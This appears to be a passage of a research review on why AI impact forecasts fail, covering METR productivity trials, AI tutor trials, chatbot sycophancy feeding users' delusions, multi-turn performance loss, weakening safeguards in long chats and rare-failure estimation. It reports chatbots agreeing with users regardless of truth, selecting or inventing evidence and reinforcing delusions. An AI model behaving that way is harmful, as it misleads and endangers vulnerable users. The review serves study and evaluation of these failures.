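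Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they knew better. The projects were large and complex, and much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The researchers call this analysis speculative because the study was too small to test each cause separately.

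### The 2026 follow-up

The tools in that trial are long out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

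Both intervals include zero, and METR also distrusts the averages because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One wrote that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours without AI. AI cuts three of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other seven, so the total falls from 100 hours to 73, a saving of 27%. If the developer submits only those seven tasks, the experiment will show no saving.

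METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a single task took. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, and that its figures were likely to understate the gain. If so, AI went from slowing experienced developers down to speeding them up within about a year, and a correct forecast of the early 2025 slowdown would soon have been out of date.

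A later METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), didn't require anyone to work without AI. It gave all participants the same task, making a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoids the selection problem, and the result went in the direction most people would have guessed. But the pilot covers only one task, and because it compares two models with each other, it can't show how people would have done without AI.

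When one person works faster, the whole organisation may also gain less. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output rose by less. With AI agents, the reason was code review, in which colleagues check changes before adding them to the product. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. A forecast based only on the programmer and the model would have left out these effects of review.

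### AI tutors in Sierra Leone and Tennessee

Two randomized trials of AI tutors in schools, both reported in 2026, had similar aims but very different results. In the more favourable trial, *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026), Google and its partner studied 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned half of the classes in each school and year group to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. After eight weeks, these students scored 0.26 standard deviations higher in mathematics than students in the other classes, which would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The interval around this estimate is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

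Teachers set the goals of each lesson, wrote opening questions for Gemini, had students work in pairs, and led a discussion afterwards. Teachers in the comparison classes had received the same training but gave their usual lessons. The trial therefore tested a whole way of teaching, and its results don't show how much the model contributed apart from the lesson plan or the work in pairs.

Google's researchers were surprised by how much the classes used the tool. They expected modest use, since students rarely take up educational software when it is voluntary, but 69% of students completed the requested 12 hours, and the average was about 15 hours.

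The second trial found a much smaller gain. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Randomly chosen students used Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The website included an AI tutor, Khanmigo, which the researchers had set to coach students rather than give answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Khan Academy without AI produces similar gains, so the tutor may have added nothing.

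Students could choose whether to ask Khanmigo for help. Almost all of them tried it, but few used it much. The median student wrote to it on a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

The two trials differ in country, length and product, so nobody can be certain which difference explains the results. One plausible explanation is how students used the tool, since the larger gain came where teachers planned its use and set aside time for it. The students' starting level may matter too. In Sierra Leone, students who started one standard deviation above the average gained an estimated 0.45 standard deviations or so, while those who started one standard deviation below gained only about 0.06. The Tennessee students were in remedial sessions, so their small gain fits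 this pattern. The alternative to the tutor also differed, because Sierra Leone has a shortage of qualified teachers.

Whether AI appears to help or harm students can depend on when researchers test them. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found only 20 studies with strong causal evidence among more than 800 papers. Students did better at mathematics practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but results were mixed when they later worked without it. Tools designed to guide students through the reasoning looked more promising than general chatbots. Khanmigo was designed this way, but that was not enough to make students use it.

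### How users change when the model does

A forecast can also fail because people adapt to the tool. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*, measured this adaptation with image models. They showed nearly 1,900 participants a picture and gave each person ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts. They randomly assigned each participant OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which a language model first rewrote each prompt. Participants did not know which one they were using.

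People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target. They also wrote longer and more descriptive prompts, so their better results might have come from the model, from the prompts or from both. The researchers separated the two by running prompts written for one model on the other. If Q(model, prompts) is the average similarity to the target, then:

total gain = [Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)] + [Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)]

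About half of the improvement from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 came from giving the old prompts to the new model, and the other half came from the prompts people wrote once they had it. A developer who tested DALL-E 3 on prompts from DALL-E 2's users would have predicted an improvement, but only about half as large as the real one.

Automatic prompt rewriting, which designers add to help users, reduced the benefit of DALL-E 3 by 58%. Someone who types a few vague words may welcome the added detail, but these participants had an exact picture in mind, and the rewriting could make their prompt describe it less accurately.

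People also change what they use AI for. Ghahramani (2026) reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that the share of students' questions aimed at building skills rose from 68% in the first week to 90% in the last, while the share that asked for solutions fell from 25% to 10%. The teachers may have caused this as much as Gemini did. Some developers in METR's second experiment started trying different kinds of tasks because agents were good at them. For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI, as well as how much time it saved. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display that would have taken too long to build by hand. AI saves many hours of work on the display, but the researcher would never have spent those hours, and the display may be worth much less than they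 are.

### When the direction is foreseeable

The direction of the effect is easiest to predict when one partner is much better than the other and the person can hand over the whole task. In the meta-analysis, the average g for augmentation rose to 0.74 where the AI was better than the person, and in those experiments the AI usually received the complete case. The Oxford patients had to describe their cases to the models and then pick out the right suggestion, so their final answers didn't reflect the models' greater knowledge.

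When the person was the stronger partner, pairs in the meta-analysis did better than either partner alone, but the developers in METR's first trial became slower. These results seem to disagree because the studies measured different things. Most experiments in the meta-analysis scored the quality of an answer, and an expert can reject a bad suggestion without lowering the score. METR measured time, and reading a bad suggestion takes time even if the developer rejects it.

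Suppose that usable code from the AI saves s minutes, that a share p of its suggestions are usable, and that checking each one takes c minutes. The average saving per suggestion is then:

saving = p × s − c

If a usable code suggestion saves a developer 20 minutes and checking each suggestion takes 10, AI saves time only if more than half of its suggestions are usable. At 44%, the developer loses an average of 1.2 minutes per suggestion, and at 60% saves 2. Near the break-even point, a modestly better model or slightly faster checking can turn a loss into a saving. At 95%, the average saving is 9 minutes, so a forecaster can be wrong about each of the numbers and still correctly predict that AI saves time.

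A model's ability is less useful for forecasting its effect on learning. A tutor that can solve every problem can either explain the solution or let the student avoid thinking about it. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether students will use the tutor, what they will ask, and whether they will have it during the test. Planned lessons make the first two easier to predict, but even in Sierra Leone the people who designed the trial underestimated how much students would use the tool.

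These conditions are also easier to recognise after the results are known. METR gave its expert forecasters detailed information about the study, including the software projects and how many of the developers had used AI tools before. On average, the experts still predicted that AI would cut the developers' time by more than a third.

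## How feedback builds up over a long conversation

Most experiments on how well people do with a model use short conversations or separate tasks. In a long conversation, each reply affects what the user says next, which affects the model's next reply. A slight bias on either side may fade after a few turns or keep growing, and testing single replies can't show which.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, proposed that this loop helps explain why some people developed delusions while using chatbots. A user voices a suspicion and the chatbot treats it as reasonable. The user becomes more confident and says so, and this stronger message becomes part of the context for the next reply. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

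To test the idea, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user whose colleagues had gone to lunch without them, while another copy played the chatbot. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message. Over 300 conversations, a one-unit rise in the user's paranoia predicted a 0.45-unit rise in the chatbot's next message, and a one-unit rise in the chatbot's paranoia predicted a 0.37-unit rise in the user's next message. Multiplying the two gives about 0.17, so only about 17% of a change remains after it passes to the other speaker and back. The change would soon fade unless the speakers also built on their own earlier messages.

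The experiment shows that such a loop can occur between two language models. It can't show how people would react, and the researchers had told the chatbot to play various characters, some of which encouraged paranoia.

### Why chatbots tend to agree

Sycophancy, or agreeing with users whether or not they are right, comes largely from post-training, in which developers often use people's ratings of replies to decide which behaviour to strengthen. People tend to prefer information that supports their beliefs, so they rate some replies highly for agreeing with them, and training strengthens agreement along with accuracy. An obvious case occurred in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o much more sycophantic.

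Dohnány and colleagues describe this as a proxy failure. The developer wants replies that are good for people in the long run but trains the model on something easier to measure, much as a university might judge researchers by how often they are cited. The side effects can be hard to foresee. In one study Dohnány and colleagues cite, training a model to be more empathetic also made it more likely to promote conspiracy theories and give incorrect information.

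### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

One might blame a growing delusion on careless thinking by the user. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this explanation with a mathematical model of a user who draws correct conclusions from the evidence, given what they assume about the chatbot. In their example, the user is unsure whether vaccines are safe. The true answer is that they are, but the chatbot doesn't know this either. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

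1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their belief. Someone who is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous says so in 70% of rounds, and says in the others that they are safe.
2. The chatbot finds two pieces of evidence, such as news stories. Because vaccines are safe, each piece has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing to danger. If they were dangerous, the chances would be the other way round.
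3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever will most strengthen the user's belief in the opinion they have just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

The chatbot gives a sycophantic reply with probability π and an impartial one otherwise. It does not aim to convince the user of either view. A "naive" user assumes that π is zero. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of π between 50% and 70% for several leading models and treat these as a rough estimate.

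The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy (π). Every user began with 50% confidence in each view, and a conversation counted as a catastrophic spiral if the user's confidence in the false view reached 99%. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, because the user received no reliable evidence and was equally likely to become certain of either view. Even a π of 0.1 raised the rate significantly.

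They also tried a chatbot that made up evidence at random, whatever the user had said. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic chatbot at every level above zero. False evidence can therefore mislead people without sycophancy, but it misleads them more often when it agrees with their opinion.

### How true evidence can mislead

Chandra and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot caused spirals even if it could report only true evidence. The rate was lower than with a chatbot that could make things up, but it still rose with π, and even at π = 0.1 it was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

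Their numbers show why. Suppose a truthful chatbot is sycophantic in every round. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can support this unless both pieces of evidence point to safety. The chance that it has something suitable is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. If the user says that vaccines are safe, the chatbot reports evidence of danger only if both pieces point that way, which has a probability of (2/5)², or 16%. For a user with confidence q in the false view,

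chance of evidence for the false view = 0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

| User's confidence in the false view | With the truthful but sycophantic chatbot | With an impartial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 40% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 71% | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 59% | 40% |
| 99% | 64% | 40% |

A naive user treats each piece of evidence as a random sample. Evidence of danger would be 1.5 times as likely if vaccines were dangerous, so each piece of it multiplies the user's odds on the false view by 1.5. Each piece of evidence for safety divides the odds by 1.5. On average, the user therefore drifts towards the false view when more than half of the evidence supports it, which happens when q is above about 0.71, and back towards the truth when q is below that level.

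A little bad luck can take an undecided user across the threshold. Seeing three more pieces of evidence for danger than for safety raises their confidence in the false view to 77%, and a difference of twelve raises it above 99%. Calculation shows that about 15% of undecided users reach 99% confidence in the false view within 100 rounds, compared with less than 1% of those with an impartial chatbot. Most of the others become confident of the truth, some faster than they would have with an impartial chatbot, because sycophancy also strengthens true beliefs.

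The threshold of 0.71 depends on both the chatbot and the user. With an impartial chatbot, 40% of the evidence supports the false view whatever the user believes, so there is no threshold. There is also no threshold if the user asks for the case for and the case against equally often, because the sycophantic chatbot then provides evidence for the false view in 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 40% of rounds. If the chatbot is sycophantic in only 60% of rounds, the threshold rises to about 0.85. Below about 42% of rounds there is no threshold, but sycophancy still slows the return to the truth for users who have begun to doubt it.

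If a tester sends the truthful chatbot equal numbers of messages for and against vaccines, 40% of its replies will support the false view, the same share as for an impartial chatbot. Comparing the replies to the two kinds of message would reveal the sycophancy. But to find the threshold, the tester would still need to know how users express their beliefs and how much each reply changes those beliefs.

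### Users who know about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues next simulated users who had been warned about sycophancy. These users didn't know at first how sycophantic the chatbot was, but they knew how a sycophantic chatbot would choose its replies. They estimated the chatbot's sycophancy and the safety of vaccines at the same time. If the chatbot agreed suspiciously often, they gave its evidence less weight.

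The warning greatly reduced the rate of spirals but didn't eliminate them. With a chatbot that could make things up, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. It fell again above about 0.6, because users could easily tell that the chatbot was agreeing with everything. With a truthful but sycophantic chatbot, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial one whenever π was 0.2 or more. Warned users fared worse with this chatbot than with the one that could make things up, probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of bias than invented ones.

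The absolute risk for warned users is small because their assumptions about the chatbot are correct, and people with correct assumptions are rarely wrong when they are 99% confident. Averaged evenly over all levels of sycophancy, at most about 1% of these users can ever reach 99% confidence in the false view. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a slight increase matters when a billion people use chatbots.

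Real people may react differently to a warning. Chandra and colleagues mention two users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose chat transcripts show that they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral. Torres, an accountant, started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. In other studies, some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

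Chandra and colleagues argue that if perfect reasoners are vulnerable, it isn't surprising that real people are. That is reasonable, but real people could still be at less risk than the model's simulated users. Those users have no other source of information, while a real person may talk to a doctor or a friend. Someone who hardly changes their mind in response to a chatbot would also be safer than the model's perfect reasoner. The simulations show that sycophancy can cause a spiral without any mistake in reasoning, but they don't show how often this happens.

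### Evidence from real chat logs

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for feedback loops in 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Most came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. At least ten had mainly used GPT-4o. Many believed that the chatbot was conscious, or that they had discovered a grand scientific theory with mystical elements.

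A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. It gave this label to 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'. The researchers then fitted a statistical model with four paths of influence: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, and from each to its own later messages. In this model, every delusional message adds to an influence that then decays:

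influence now = e^(−λ) × (previous influence + new delusional messages)

Here λ sets the speed of decay. The half-life, ln 2 / λ, is the number of messages by the affected speaker that it takes for the influence to halve. Multiplying the influence by a strength, β, gives its effect on the log-odds that the next message is delusional. The last two columns of the table use the average estimates to show how one delusional message multiplies those odds:

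| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life in messages | Odds at the next message | Odds at the third message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.10 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 |

A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect had almost gone two replies later. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. Each speaker's earlier messages had a much more lasting effect on that speaker's own later messages.

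The influence of a delusional message has a half-life of two or three messages, but it accumulates when new delusional messages arrive before the effect of the old ones has faded. Because chatbots wrote delusional messages often, their influence on themselves was the largest of the four on average, at 1.09 log-odds units compared with 0.24 to 0.39 for the others. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, this influence alone multiplied the odds of a delusional message by more than seven. Users' influence on themselves had an effect that large in only 2.8% of their messages.

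This suggests that agreement with the user is only part of the problem. Once a chatbot has endorsed a delusion, its own words remain in the context, and it is likely to continue the text in a similar way. A developer who measures only how a chatbot answers a deluded user's first message will miss this. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after giving a bad reply.

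To test whether the influence ran both ways, the researchers removed the path from chatbot to user and refitted the model. This one-way model fitted the data much worse. The two-way model had only three more parameters, yet twice the difference in log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, was 2,988. The chatbot's messages therefore helped to predict the user's next message, even after allowing for the user's own earlier messages.

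Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that prediction doesn't prove causation. Causation is even harder to establish because the automatic labels missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. If a chatbot repeats a delusion that the labels missed in the user's message, its reply will help predict the user's next message even if it has no effect on the user. The analysis doesn't account for these errors, so they could explain some of the apparent influence.

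The 19 people also weren't a random sample. They had suffered serious delusions and chose to donate their logs to research on harm from chatbots. The results describe how delusional conversations may develop, but they can't show how many long conversations become delusional, or what happens to people who get an odd reply from a chatbot and end the conversation.

### Would the delusions have arisen anyway?

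Some researchers doubt that chatbots are creating a new kind of illness. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long built books, films, music and new technologies into their delusions. A person who once believed that the television was sending them messages might now believe this of ChatGPT. On this view, the chatbot affects what the delusion is about, but the person would have become deluded without it. Carlbring and Andersson do accept that sycophantic models may reinforce psychotic thinking.

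The number of chatbot users makes this rival view hard to dismiss. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 700 million weekly users, the figure Dohnány and colleagues give for 2025, that would be nearly half a million people. Many of them would surely have been ill anyway, so even hundreds of reported cases can't show that chatbots cause delusions. Cause may also run partly the other way. The review *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* considers it equally plausible that already vulnerable people use chatbots more heavily, which then makes their condition worse.

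Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) reply in *Characterizing the spiral* that chatbots differ from older technologies because they may help to construct the delusion. A television programme is the same for every viewer, but a chatbot adopts the user's language, produces material about them and can continue for as long as they like. This is a good reason to expect a stronger effect, though Augustin and colleagues present their account as a framework for further research.

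The best test would be to randomly assign vulnerable people to more or less sycophantic chatbots and see who became deluded, but this would be unethical. Chat logs combined with medical records may provide better evidence than chat logs alone. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' logs with their psychiatric history and treatment. This could show whether symptoms began before heavy chatbot use, but something else, such as a bereavement or lack of sleep, might still have caused both the symptoms and the heavy use.

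Both views can be partly right. A chatbot might not affect whether someone becomes ill but still prolong the illness or strengthen a belief. Mehta and colleagues note that many people have some delusional ideas, and that how convinced and preoccupied they are matters more clinically than whether they have such ideas.

### Ordinary tasks spread over several messages

Long conversations can also go wrong when nobody is deluded and the task has a clear right answer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, including programming tasks, database queries and school maths problems, and split each into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, the user first asks how long before a boy is ready for a snowball fight, and later mentions how many snowballs he needs,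 how fast he makes them and how fast they melt.

The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations. On average, the models scored 39% lower when the information arrived piece by piece than when they received the whole instruction at once. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to make performance worse.

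Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times. They measured aptitude, or what a model can do on a good run, by the 90th percentile of its scores, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude was only 16% lower in conversations than with single messages, but unreliability more than doubled. In conversations, the gap between a good and a bad run of the same instruction was about 50 points out of 100. The result of a single conversation is therefore much harder to predict than a benchmark of single messages would suggest.

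Even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from sampling, a gap of around 30 points remained, because rounding differences can still make replies diverge.

When Laban and colleagues looked for causes, they found that models often proposed a full solution before they had enough information, and filled the gaps with assumptions. The models then relied too heavily on their earlier attempts, even after the user had supplied facts that contradicted those attempts. Long replies probably made this worse by introducing more assumptions. The two models that reasoned before answering, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their replies were about a third longer.

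The simulated user was unrealistic. It split instructions into as many pieces as possible, but it always had the information it needed, and the conversation ended as soon as the model gave a right answer. Laban and colleagues think the decline is probably larger in real conversations. That may be true when users never mention an important fact, but real users can also notice a wrong assumption and object to it.

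### Newer models and real questions

More recent models still do worse when information arrives gradually. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models on the same six types of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. Grok scored highest when it received everything at once, but Luna's score fell least in conversation, so ordinary benchmark scores don't show which model will be least affected.

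Letting models look things up doesn't remove the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a decline with every document retrieval method it tested. Splitting a question into pieces also changed which documents the system found, so the model could start from worse evidence even if it understood the conversation perfectly.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) provides similar evidence from follow-up questions that patients had actually asked. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5's lead shrank from 17 points to about 9 by the third question. However, the follow-up questions may have been harder, so the fall can't all be attributed to the length of the conversation.

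The decline isn't universal. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests how well AI assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5 remained almost stable as the state of the conversation changed, while the open models degraded by 43% to 100%. Training can also help. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used a model's own behaviour on complete instructions as the training target for conversations in which the same information arrived gradually. Small open models trained this way reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. This is strong evidence that the decline comes from how developers train models rather than a basic limit of conversation.

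### How a model's earlier replies affect later ones

Laban and colleagues ended each conversation with a message that repeated everything the user had said. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%. The model scored 90.9% when it received the same list of facts without any earlier conversation. In both cases the final message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining 14-point difference must come from the earlier conversation in its context.

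Li and colleagues tested this influence more directly. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages and replaced every earlier reply by the model with the word "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final answer again. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but individual results changed much more, in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51% of the conversations that had failed now succeeded, and 15% of those that had succeeded now failed. The edit helped all five models call software tools correctly but made most of them worse at programming, where an earlier draft may contain useful work.

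In a further experiment on 237 conversations that had gone badly, the researchers replaced one reply at a time and let the model redo the rest. In 64% of these conversations, at least one such replacement improved the result. Running a model again can change its answer even without an edit, so these figures overstate the influence of earlier replies. In a check on 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, edited reruns still did better on average than unedited ones.

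These results fit the finding that, in delusional conversations, chatbots' own earlier messages strongly influenced their later ones. But Li and colleagues kept the user's messages fixed. In a real conversation, a different reply would also have changed what the user wrote next, so their experiment measures only the model's part of the feedback.

### When users correct the model

A user who notices a mistake can interrupt the loop. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that these experiments make models look worse than they are because the simulated users never object to a wrong assumption. They only supply the next piece of information, which the model may take as approval. GPT-5.2's score still fell from over 90% to 48.5% under these conditions, but it recovered to 72.6% when another language model first rewrote the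 whole conversation as one clear request.

They also claim that larger or better-trained models can't solve the problem, because the user's messages leave out necessary information. This doesn't fit the experiment, since the user has supplied everything by the last message. The success of *Found in Conversation* also counts against the claim. Their point about passive users is more convincing, but they didn't test users who correct the model, so their work doesn't show how much of the decline corrections would prevent.

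Some users in ChatBench and the Oxford trial did make such corrections, but people can correct a mistake only if they can recognise it. A person can easily point out that a program crashes or that the model has misunderstood a request, but will find it harder to correct a diagnosis or a theory of physics they cannot check.

Corrections can also make a right answer wrong. Dohnány and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots give up their initial position too readily when users challenge them. If a model gives way whenever someone objects, its accuracy after an objection depends on whether the user is right.

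### Safeguards in long chats

Developers have found that safety training can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal thoughts but, after many messages, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. A test containing only the first message would have shown the safeguard working.

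Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models maintained over 95% reliability in a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI based the conversations on real situations and selected them because failure was likely, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. The result shows that developers can improve behaviour in long conversations once they test for it.

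In May 2026, OpenAI described further changes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. A harmless-looking request can mean something different if the user showed signs of distress earlier in the conversation, so OpenAI trained ChatGPT to take those signs into account. In its tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the rates before and after the changes, so these figures don't show how often ChatGPT still failed.

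Users sometimes show warning signs in one conversation and make the risky request in another. ChatGPT can now keep short notes about serious safety concerns for a limited time and use them in later conversations. To find out how it will respond to such a user, a tester may therefore need to reproduce several conversations in the right order, including the one with the risky request.

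## Behaviour too rare to appear in tests

A model can answer the same messages safely thousands of times before it gives a harmful reply, so a tester who reproduces the right conversation may still see nothing wrong. Other failures occur only in response to a message that almost nobody sends. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate how often such failures will happen, and some work even if the failure never occurs in testing.

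### The arithmetic of scale

If each conversation has the same small probability p of a failure, independently of the others, the chance that a test of n conversations includes no failures is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

In the earlier example, a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, although a billion conversations would include about 100 failures. The developer would need about 30 million test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once beforehand.

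If a model goes through a million test conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at 95% confidence. That would mean about 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, and at that volume a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur thousands of times daily, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

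Measuring a failure's rate takes more data than detecting the failure. The relative error of a count is roughly one divided by its square root, so a developer needs about 100 failures to estimate a rate to within 10%. For the one-in-10-million failure, that takes about a billion test conversations.

Near-perfect scores can therefore hide real differences. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that models with accuracies above 99.9% had estimated failure rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4. The failures also clustered. For one small OpenAI model, about 82% of failures occurred with particular values in the question, such as a fraction of 2/7 in a maths problem about coloured balls. A test without that fraction would make the model look much more reliable than it is.

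### Rare messages and rare replies

A failure rate of one in 10 million can arise in two ways. One message in 10 million might always cause the failure, or every message might have a one-in-10-million chance of causing it. Asking for more replies to the same message helps testers find the failure only in the second case. In the first, they have to find a message that causes it.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss when it checks only one reply per request. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around safety training, to five fairly small open models. When they generated one reply per request by always choosing the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, Llama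 gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

Another language model judged which replies were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate these figures. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged reply even if the tested model never gave a harmful one. The experiment is good evidence that checking a single reply per request misses rare failures, but the percentages depend heavily on the judge's accuracy.

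Testers can also search for messages that cause failures. This may reveal a problem that the developer can fix, but it doesn't show how often people will send such messages. A search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss more common ones.

### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to use the information in tests that the model passes. For each query (a single input to the model), they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it will show the behaviour of interest:

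p(x) = P(the reply shows the behaviour | query x)

Two queries may both get a safe reply in a test even if one has a one-in-ten chance of producing an unsafe reply and the other has a one-in-a-million chance. Recording only that both replies were safe discards this difference.

The researchers use these probabilities to define several kinds of risk over n queries. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad reply if the model answers each query once:

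worst-query risk = max p(xᵢ)

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst-query risk is also one in a million, but the aggregate risk is 63%. A third measure, behaviour frequency, is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

To forecast these risks, the researchers first convert each elicitation probability into a score that spreads out very small values:

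ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores in the test. For each, they estimate S(ψ), the share of all queries that would score higher, and fit a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. To find the score that only one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n, solve for the score and convert it back to a probability:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

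pₙ = e^(−e^(−ψₙ))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank by a third when the queries became ten times rarer. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third at every further step:

| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability it exceeds | Source |
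|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
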